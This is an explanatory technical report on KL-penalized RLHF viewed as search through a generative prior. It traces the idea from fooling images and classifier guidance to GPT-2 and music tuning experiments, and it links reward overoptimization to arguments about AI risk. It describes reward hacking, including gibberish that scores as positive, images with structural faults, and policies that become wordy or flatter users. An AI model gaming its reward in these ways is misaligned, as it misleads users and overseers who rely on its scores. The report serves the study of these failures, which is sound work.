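# KL-regularized language model policies as search through a generative prior

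## Searching for high scores through a generative model

A KL-regularized language model policy is a language model that its developers have tuned to earn high scores from a second model, under a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT. The tuning can be described as a search through all possible texts, in which training moves towards those the second model scores very highly. The starting model shapes that search because it already produces realistic text. It serves as a generative prior, which is a model of realistic outputs that a search for high scores runs through or stays close to.

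A scorer, in this report, is any learned model that gives an output a number to maximize, such as an image classifier, which gives a picture a confidence for each label it knows. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) searched directly for images that a classifier would label with near-certainty, and found patterns that no person would recognize, some of them much like television static. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) ran the search through a second network that had learned to generate realistic images, and found pictures that a person could name. Both papers used a version of AlexNet, a well-known classifier design, so the difference comes mostly from limiting the search to images the second network could produce.

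Language models have scorers and generators too, but developers combine them differently from how the 2016 experiment did, and this difference affects how far the same holds for text.

### The language model and its scorer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Drawing one, appending it and repeating gives a whole response, so the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over the response's tokens:

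$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The model's probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run web text, books and code through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his RLHF course that pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens.

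A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. It answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further as an assistant, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. This further training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. By the end of instruction tuning, the model's samples are mostly readable, and it gives random strings of tokens almost no probability.

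It still has no number for how good a response is. The number comes from a reward model, a scorer of text. People, or nowadays often another AI system, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then fits a score $r(x, y)$ so that the chance of one response $y$ beating another response $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y)\big)}$$

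This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of comparisons. A response that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88 per cent. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, Lambert stresses that the procedure combines helpfulness, honesty and other qualities into one scalar, although people might want to weigh them separately.

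A more important limit here is that annotators compare responses written by language models, and nearly all of these are readable. Annotators rarely rank one string of gibberish against another, so the reward model's scores for gibberish aren't based on human judgment.

### Training in four steps

Once the reward model exists, developers keep two copies of the language model. The copy in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here an action is a complete response, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The other copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the instruction-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, and its weights stay frozen.

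The training loop, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, goes like this:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. An optimizer changes the policy's weights to make above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less so. In the simplest version the change is proportional to $A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more probable, and $A$ is the amount by which the response beat the average.
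4. The updated policy generates the next batch, and the loop runs again, often for thousands of batches or more.

The policy generates every response that is scored in this loop. Training therefore begins with texts the reference model was already likely to write, whereas a search over pixels can begin from random noise. If the policy has practically no chance of sampling a high-scoring string of nonsense, training has practically no chance of reinforcing it. This provides some protection even without a penalty. The protection weakens over time because each round changes which texts the policy is likely to sample in the next, and many small changes can move the policy far from the reference model.

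### The KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if developers maximized only the reward, the best possible policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spread it over several if they tied, which they call distribution collapse. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because reward alone gives no credit for variety. With an imperfect reward model, the highest-scoring text may also be one that the model has scored wrongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the exploitation of such errors as the reason for adding a penalty.

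The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between policy and reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

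Take a prompt with only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence to 0.511. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions, and it also violates the triangle inequality. People still commonly call it "KL distance". Lambert did so in his lectures and issued a correction after a viewer objected.

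This asymmetry makes the penalty a much stronger guard against strange text than against monotonous text. If the policy drops "no", which is half of the reference model's output, and always answers "yes", the KL divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the reference model instead gives a readable answer nearly always and a line of gibberish one time in a million, and the policy comes to produce the gibberish half the time, the divergence is about 6.2 nats. Lambert describes this as the intuition behind the choice of direction, which penalizes a policy heavily for putting substantial probability where the reference model puts little.

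Longer responses can accumulate a larger KL penalty because each token adds its own log ratio to the total. If a policy always returned the same response, its KL divergence from the reference model would be the negative logarithm of that response's probability under the reference model. In an invented example, a 50-token response would give a divergence of 55 nats if the reference model assigned each token a one-in-three chance, and 345 nats if it assigned each a one-in-a-thousand chance. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementations usually spread the penalty over the tokens and add the reward model's score once, at the end.

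Putting the pieces together, the KL-penalized objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with the divergence averaged over the prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward a nat of divergence must buy to be worth having. Go back to "yes" and "no" at even odds, and let the reward be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With $\beta = 1$ the best policy answers "yes" 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it answers "yes" more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A large $\beta$ pins the policy to the reference model, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe comes back. (They also show that the best policy for any $\beta$ has an exact formula, with the reference model as a Bayesian prior.) Much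 work on RLHF, in Lambert's account, goes into how best to spend a "KL budget", the total divergence a developer is prepared to allow.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reference model in this objective both a language prior and a trust region, because it keeps the policy near text of reasonable quality and near the region where the reward model had training data. These two protections usually go together, but a text can be good English and still be of a kind that was missing from the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

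### Three things a search can change

Any search for high scores has to vary something, and the three main candidates differ in what they allow the result to be.

The most direct method is to search over raw outputs, changing pixels in an image or tokens in a string and keeping whatever raises the score. This search doesn't favour realistic outputs unless someone adds a term for realism. The 2014 images that looked like television static came from a search like this.

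The search can also change the input code of a frozen generator instead of changing the output directly. An image generator turns a code, a list of numbers often drawn at random, into a picture. In the 2016 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept the weights of both the generator and the classifier fixed and adjusted only the code. This search can return only pictures that the generator can produce, even if other pictures would score higher.

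The generator does restrict the search, but it can still produce bad pictures. It is trained on codes from a particular distribution, and an optimizer can push the code away from that distribution. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) attributes an earlier method's degraded images to input noise that had drifted from the standard Gaussian distribution. *MIRA* (2025) reports that simply maximizing the score over the input noise often yields oversaturated or unnatural pictures with high scores. It also reports that two nearby noise vectors can produce markedly different images, so keeping the noise close to its starting point may not be enough to prevent the problem.

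Finally, the search can change the generator's own weights. The outputs it is likely to produce then shift during training, so its original realism is no longer guaranteed. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) warns that this can produce images that exploit the reward model's errors, much as adversarial attacks do. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) cites the same danger among its reasons for keeping the generator fixed and learning a change to the input noise instead. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) tunes an image generator's weights by reinforcement learning with a KL constraint. Image quality fell significantly when the constraint was removed on two of its tasks, composing scenes from described objects and rendering written text.

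Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, so *Flow-GRPO* is a closer precedent than the 2016 experiment. A frozen generator cannot produce some outputs at all, whereas a KL penalty only discourages them, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. How well the reference model works as a generative prior therefore depends on $\beta$, how long training runs and how large the reward model's errors are. Lambert writes that a KL penalty to the reference model is the most common form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026, but that many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers turn it off. Their policies still start from the pretrained model, but without an explicit penalty for moving away from it.

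### The bearing on arguments about AI risk

The comparison between images and text has drawn attention outside machine learning because it bears on a wider argument about advanced AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out that argument to look for holes in it. The argument starts from the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, partly because training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Part of the debate is about what happens when such a system learns its goal imperfectly. If the learned goal is a scorer, and the system searches hard enough for whatever scores highest, the result may be as far from what people wanted as television static is from a motorcycle. One reply, based on the generative prior, is that trained systems produce things that resemble their training data instead of searching all possible outputs, so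 they never reach the strange extremes.

For text, the reply is stronger against some failures than others. Developers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Lambert says this can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language or a flood of special characters. Such output is degenerate text, meaning it no longer works as language. The reference model gives most of it very low probability, so the KL penalty for producing it is large. But Lambert also lists models that grow wordy because longer answers score better, and models that tell users what they want to hear. These are fluent exploits, readable responses that earn a high score through a flaw in the scorer. People often write padded or flattering answers, so the reference model already gives them a fair probability, and the penalty for producing more of them is small.

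## Images, 2014 to 2023: from fooling patterns to guided generators

The simplest search for a high-scoring image changes the pixels directly. For every pixel, one can compute whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise a chosen output of the classifier. The search takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

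Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x_t)$ is the output to raise, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of such methods, shows that when this search starts from random pixels and raises the output for "bell pepper", the classifier ends up labelling the image a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Google's DeepDream pictures of 2015 came from the same kind of search, applied to all the units in one layer of a network at once.

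### Fooling images

In their 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues called such results fooling images. They mostly used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. The search kept the best image so far for each category, randomly changed one of these images, and replaced the stored image in any category where the changed one scored higher.

When every pixel could change independently, the search took no more than 50 generations to produce unrecognizable images that a classifier of handwritten digits identified as each digit with 99.99 per cent confidence. The AlexNet classifier, which had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59 per cent, although images for 45 categories reached 99 per cent.

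"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also tests a different way of describing an image. A small network took in the position of a pixel and returned its colour, and evolution changed this network instead of the pixels. Such a network easily produces symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence in the images rose to 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs, but the images were still unrecognizable. Many had some feature of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

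For the comparison with text, it matters that the same kind of description can also produce recognizable pictures. Users of PicBreeder, a website where people choose which images survive, had bred pictures of recognizable objects, and AlexNet often gave them related labels. The search could therefore have found such pictures, as the researchers had hoped. But the search space also contained unrecognizable pictures with high scores, and nothing in the search favoured the recognizable ones.

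Their explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate categories. It estimates $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of category $c$ given image $x$, and the region it assigns to a category can be far larger than the region real examples occupy. A generative model would also estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, so one could distrust a confident label on an improbable image. In 2014 no generative model could model such varied photographs well enough to test the idea.

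Retraining the classifier with fooling images labelled as their own category had mixed results. Fifteen rounds didn't protect the digit classifier. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images in the fooling category, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the images. Even when the search was run against the average of three different classifiers, it found images classified with at least 90 per cent confidence in 231 categories.

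### Realism by hand

Other researchers added rules about what photographs look like. Some discouraged noise by subtracting total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, from the objective. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Some methods penalized extreme pixel values, and others shifted the image randomly between steps to favour patterns that still worked when moved slightly.

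Nguyen and colleagues found in their 2019 survey that these rules made the images much easier to interpret but mainly matched local statistics, such as smoothness and colour. An image for "bell pepper" might contain several scattered shiny green fragments but no whole pepper. A learned model of images has an advantage here because it is hard to write down a rule for how the parts of an object fit together.

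### The 2016 generator experiment

The 2016 experiment used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had earlier trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The version that worked best took 4,096 activations from one of CaffeNet's last layers as its input. Its training favoured pictures that were close to the original photograph, that produced similar features in a network, and that another network could not tell from real ones.

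The search by Nguyen and colleagues then went as follows:

1. Freeze the weights of the generator $G$ and of the classifier.
2. Feed a code $h$ to the generator, which returns a picture $G(h)$.
3. Feed the picture to the classifier and read off the activation $a$ of the chosen output.
4. Trace the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the code, and change the code so that the activation rises.
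5. Repeat with the new code.

The objective was the activation minus a small penalty on the size of the code:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \big( a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert \big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

This is the L2 term, which discourages large numbers in the code. The method also clipped each number to between zero and three standard deviations of the values that real photographs produce. The paper reports that clipping substantially improved the pictures, so the search still needed limits on the generator's input even though the generator was frozen.

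They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated the output and how recognizable it was. They chose $\lambda$, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. This choice depended on human judgment, and they could not have made it from the activation score alone.

The results depended heavily on which layer of CaffeNet the code came from. With codes from earlier layers, the search produced repeated fragments, like the scattered peppers. A number in a late layer affects the whole picture, but the authors suggest that a number in an early layer describes only a small patch, so the search has to tune every patch with no information about the overall layout.

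Image quality was best when the classifier had the same architecture as CaffeNet, the network whose features the generator had learned to invert. It was lower for GoogLeNet and lowest for ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's. A mismatch between generator and classifier would explain this, but GoogLeNet and ResNet are also much deeper, and according to the paper, depth may weaken the gradient on its way back to the code.

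A further test complicates the idea that the generator supplied all the realism. Three new classifiers each learned 1,000 ordinary categories plus 1,000 categories of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. When the search aimed at the altered categories, the same frozen generator drew cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurry objects. The generator could therefore draw quite unrealistic things, and the good pictures depended partly on a classifier that had learned what whole objects look like.

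### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The 2016 pictures lacked variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different starting points all led to a close-up of a single plant against green. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the search as drawing samples from a probability distribution, with three terms in each step:

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) \; + \; \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) \; + \; \epsilon_3 z, \qquad z \sim N(0, 1)$$

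Here $\Delta x$ is the change made to the current image $x$.

The $\epsilon_1$ term is the prior, which moves the image towards a more typical image of any kind. The $\epsilon_2$ term is the classifier, which moves the image towards higher confidence in category $c$. The $\epsilon_3$ term adds random noise so that the search keeps exploring. Setting the weights to $(0, 1, 0)$ produces fooling images, because only the classifier then influences the search.

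If the first two terms shared one weight, their target distribution would be proportional to $p(x) \, p(c \mid x)$. Korbak and colleagues' exact formula for the best KL-penalized language model has the same form, with the reference model in place of $p(x)$.

A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input, can estimate the prior's gradient because the change it makes to an input points roughly towards more probable inputs. The best version of the method applied the three terms to the generator's code instead of to pixels, with weights of $10^{-5}$, 1 and $10^{-17}$. It produced varied pictures within a category, whereas the original method had kept returning nearly the same one. A larger prior weight pulled the samples towards generic images that no longer showed the category.

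### Classifier guidance

Diffusion models, which later became the standard image generators, start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process with a classifier that they had trained on noisy images. At each step the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Classifier guidance shifts the mean:

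$$\mu \;\to\; \mu + s \, \Sigma \, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

The scale $s$ sets how strongly the classifier influences the generated image. In theory $s = 1$ is correct, since it amounts to multiplying $p(x)$ by $p(c \mid x)$. In practice, it was too weak for a diffusion model trained without category labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50 per cent for the intended category, but they did not look like that category. With a larger scale, the probability rose to nearly 100 per cent and the images matched the category.

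Multiplying the gradient by $s$ is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$. Suppose that one image has a probability of 0.9 for the category and another has 0.5. At $s = 1$ the classifier favours the first by a factor of 1.8, and at $s = 10$ by a factor of about 357. The samples therefore concentrate on images the classifier is surest about. (If the reward is $\log p(c \mid x)$, then $s$ plays the role that $1/\beta$ plays in the KL-penalized objective.)

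Dhariwal and Nichol measured the tradeoff between fidelity and diversity on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using precision, recall and FID. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones. FID is a distance between the two sets that reflects both fidelity and diversity, and lower is better.

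| Diffusion model | Scale $s$ | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without category labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without category labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without category labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With category labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With category labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With category labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

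For the model with category labels, precision rose from 0.69 to 0.88 and recall fell from 0.63 to 0.32 as guidance strengthened. FID was best at an intermediate scale, so past some point the loss of variety outweighed the gain in fidelity. Even so, raising the scale tenfold did not produce adversarial examples. This is good evidence that a strong generative prior can withstand a lot of pressure from a classifier, at least when the generator takes part in every step and its weights stay fixed.

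### Realism from the classifier

A search can produce a fooling image only if it is free to leave the realistic images and the classifier's output rises when it does. Generators restrict the search to more realistic images. With some classifiers, the output is much less prone to rise on unrealistic images, so a plain pixel search can produce recognizable pictures without a generator.

These are robust classifiers, which researchers have trained to keep their answer when someone adds small disturbances to the image. Their gradients tend to highlight the parts of a picture that a person would point to, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain it with the image manifold, the thin, roughly smooth region of pixel space that realistic images are thought to occupy. Take a classifier output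 $f$, an image $x$ on the manifold, some random noise $u$, and the part of that noise $u_{\text{off}}$ that points away from the manifold. The classifier is robust off the manifold if this ratio is small:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho$$

They prove that for very small noise, $\rho$ also limits the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the manifold. If $\rho$ is 0.1, at least 90 per cent of the squared length comes from the component along the manifold, so a search that follows the gradient starts by moving from one realistic image towards another.

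Ordinary robust training doesn't explicitly use the manifold, so it is not obvious why it should have this effect. The authors argue that a classifier must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, but can ignore changes that lead off it without losing accuracy. A general penalty on sensitivity therefore removes sensitivity to off-manifold changes first. They call this a hypothesis and support it mostly with experiments.

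Srinivas and colleagues trained image classifiers with increasing robustness and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model. The similarity rose until robustness was moderate, then fell. Classifiers more robust than this also stopped responding to changes along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped steeply. Robustness can therefore provide only limited realism, and Srinivas and colleagues call the image-making abilities it gives a classifier rudimentary.

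Off-manifold robustness may also have helped classifier guidance. Srinivas and colleagues found that training on noisy images is one way to produce it, and Dhariwal and Nichol had trained their guiding classifier on noisy images. Some of the stability at a guidance scale of 10 could then have come from the classifier, though neither paper isolates the classifier's contribution.

### Tuning the generator's weights

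All of these methods leave the generator's weights unchanged. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which updates the weights. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action, gives one reward for the finished picture, and makes the steps that led to high-reward pictures more probable. Its objective has no KL penalty, although one variant limits the size of each update.

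They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on several rewards. Tuning on an existing predictor of aesthetic quality, trained on 176,000 human ratings, moved the model from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. A reward for small file size made it remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. A reward for large file size made it add high-frequency noise and sharp edges. This last reward was higher for images that are hard to compress, so the noise doesn't reflect a flaw in the scorer, but it shows that tuning can move a generator of realistic pictures towards the kind of texture that pixel searches produce.

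Black and colleagues name overoptimization as a common problem but chose not to study it, though later work did. *GARDO* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO raised its reward for legible text in the picture at the expense of real image quality. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same pattern when the reward is a model of human preferences. That model's score rose while other reward models' scores and the visible quality fell. The paper proposes taking gradients from a more robust version of the reward model, which applies the idea behind perceptually aligned gradients to tuning.

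The most detailed record of such a failure is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Hong, Kao and colleagues tuned a different kind of generator, Janus-Pro, which builds a picture token by token, much as a language model writes. As rewards they used a human-preference model called HPS, an object detector, and a model that checks whether the picture fits the prompt. With HPS as the reward, colours became oversaturated, and shortly after 1,200 training steps the quality measures began to collapse. Under every reward they tried, the pictures had structural faults such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

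They then tested the reward models on pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 of 202 pairs, barely above chance, and a widely used aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. These scorers therefore barely penalized malformed limbs and rackets. But the smaller Janus-Pro model was weak enough before tuning that even a flawed reward improved it in some respects. On the WISE benchmark, its realism score rose from 0.355 to 0.452 after tuning on HPS, and to 0.576 when Hong and colleagues added a reward model designed to detect structural faults.

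A person can still tell what most of these pictures show. They resemble fluent exploits more than television static, because they have faults that the scorer does not penalize but are otherwise coherent.

A KL penalty helps, and it need not lower the reward much. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 model scores 22.34 on PickScore, another model of human preferences. Tuning on PickScore with Flow-GRPO raises the score to 23.31 with a KL penalty and 23.41 without, so the penalty reduced the gain by about a tenth. On ImageReward, a preference model not used in the tuning, the version with the penalty scored slightly higher, 1.28 against 1.24.

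The KL penalty does less to preserve variety. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) shows variety disappearing without a penalty. In its experiment, DDPO raised the average aesthetic score of generated faces from 5.11 to 5.58, but the faces clustered around the original model's highest-scoring face. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) rewards variety directly and reports up to 29 per cent more of it than KL-tuned models, with the same peak reward and no more drift from the original model. This fits the asymmetry of the KL divergence, which only lightly penalizes a model for dropping outputs that the reference model would have produced.

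### Four lessons to test on text

The image experiments suggest that a search's results depend mostly on what it is allowed to change. Searches for images that AlexNet-type classifiers would score highly produced static when they changed pixels, patterned nonsense when they changed a pattern-drawing network, and recognizable objects when they changed a generator's input code. The PicBreeder pictures suggest that a search space needs to contain good outputs and also make bad high-scoring ones hard to reach. If the same holds for text, searching over raw tokens will find gibberish, and tuning a language model will find readable answers.

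A frozen generator limits the possible outputs, but this limit goes away when training changes the weights, as it does in RLHF. The guidance results therefore apply less directly to RLHF than the results from DDPO and its successors do.

Pressure from the scorer also reduces diversity, and the loss can begin while individual outputs are still improving. In image generators, guidance lowered recall as it raised precision. A language model under similar pressure should start giving similar answers before any single answer stops making sense.

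Finally, the prior must already contain the target, or something close to it. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier in their Plug and Play system with a captioning network, the system failed to draw good pictures of "people" or "giraffe", which were not categories in the generator's training set. It also produced some fooling images. This evidence is ambiguous, because the captioning network was itself easy to fool, and the same generator drew convincing alleys and hotel rooms, which were not among its training categories either. Black and colleagues give a clearer example. Their untuned model never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", and they expect that training on this prompt alone would have failed, since no attempt would have earned a useful reward. They trained on many animals and activities together, and the model improved on this prompt because what it learned from easier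 ones carried over.

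## 2016 to 2020: the KL penalty enters text generation

The KL penalty reached language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the next note of a melody, then tuned it by reinforcement learning to follow rules of composition while staying close to what it had learned from real songs. Researchers at OpenAI used the same kind of penalty for text in 2019 and 2020, and their papers include samples from policies trained with no penalty or with one that was too weak.

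People often confuse three ways a policy can fail. It can lose fluency and write degenerate text. It can lose diversity and give much the same response every time, perhaps even to different prompts. Or it can write fluent text with the wrong content, usually because the reward model scores something other than what people wanted. A penalty that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the others. For example, a policy that answers every question with the same polite sentence is still fluent but has lost its diversity.

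### Melodies and molecules

The melody network learned from 30,000 songs and chose among 38 actions at each step. Its output was dull, and about 63 per cent of its notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. Jaques and colleagues wrote a reward by hand from a composition textbook. The reward subtracted 100 points each time the network repeated a note excessively and added 3 points for a melody with a unique highest or lowest note. They considered these rules an incomplete measure of good music and relied on the pretrained network for the rest. They used the usual KL-penalized objective, with the pretrained network as the reference model.

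Tuning cut the excessive repetition to almost nothing, and in a listening test people rated the tuned melodies significantly higher than the untuned ones. Jaques and colleagues also trained a comparison network on the rules alone, starting from the same pretrained weights. Its notes had an average log probability of −3.65 under the pretrained network, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38. Jaques and colleagues call this essentially a random policy by the pretrained network's standards. That slightly overstates the drift, because truly random notes would probably score lower still. The average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and the pretrained network strongly favours some notes over others. But the comparison network had clearly drifted far from its starting point.

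This is the closest musical equivalent to a loss of fluency. All three versions of the method that used the pretrained network as a prior reduced it. The listening test did not include melodies from the network trained on rules alone, so it doesn't show how listeners would have rated them.

The evidence on diversity is weaker. Two of the three versions used the full KL penalty. The third rewarded notes to which the pretrained network assigned high probability but had no term to encourage variety, and listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the better KL version.

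A second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters. The reward combined several chemical measures with a check that the string described a valid molecule. The model could exploit this reward by repeatedly producing the one-character molecule "N", or by producing a long chain of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically well on one measure. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for both, but tuning with KL control still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent, but a measure of how drug-like the molecules were fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues note that carbon is highly likely under the pretrained model, so the prior did little to discourage such molecules.

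### Two terms in one penalty

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the KL penalty to dialogue. They tuned chatbots on recorded conversations, using rewards such as how positive the human's replies were. The chatbot could not try new replies on people during training, so its estimates of future reward were noisy for replies unlike those in the recordings. An optimizer that always picks the highest of these noisy estimates will tend to pick an overestimate. The KL penalty kept the search near replies for which data existed.

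The paper also splits the penalty into two terms, which in the notation used here are

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first term rewards responses that the reference model finds probable. The second is the policy's entropy, $H(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. According to Jaques and colleagues, the first term keeps the chatbot's words realistic and the second stops it from repeating the same few replies. Neither term measures whether a response is true or useful.

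### GPT-2 with and without the penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two style tasks, the model wrote 24-token continuations of passages from books. Labelers chose the most positive of four continuations in the first task and the most vividly descriptive in the second. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labelers preferred it to the untuned model for 88 per cent of passages in the first task and 86 per cent in the second.

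Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t (1 + 0.1 \, e_t), \qquad e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}}, -0.2, 0.2\right)$$

$\beta$ rises when the policy has drifted further than the target and falls otherwise, changing by at most 2 per cent per step. The targets were 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for descriptive text. For summaries, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the untuned model's output, so a gain of one standard deviation could offset the penalty for 10 nats of drift on news and about 33 on Reddit.

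To show what happens without a penalty, they used a reward they could compute exactly, from a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. With no penalty, the tuned model wrote the same gibberish in both samples for all three passages printed in the paper. It starts with an exclamation mark and "These These These" and ends with "easily" three times. The classifier rated such output 99.97 per cent likely to be positive.

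This is a close textual counterpart to the fooling images. But the policy began as a fluent language model, and training reinforced only text that the policy itself produced, so starting from a generative prior was not enough to keep the search among readable texts. The classifier was easy to exploit, though, because it had been trained only to separate good reviews from bad ones, not to penalize incoherence. Even in the tasks with human labels, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

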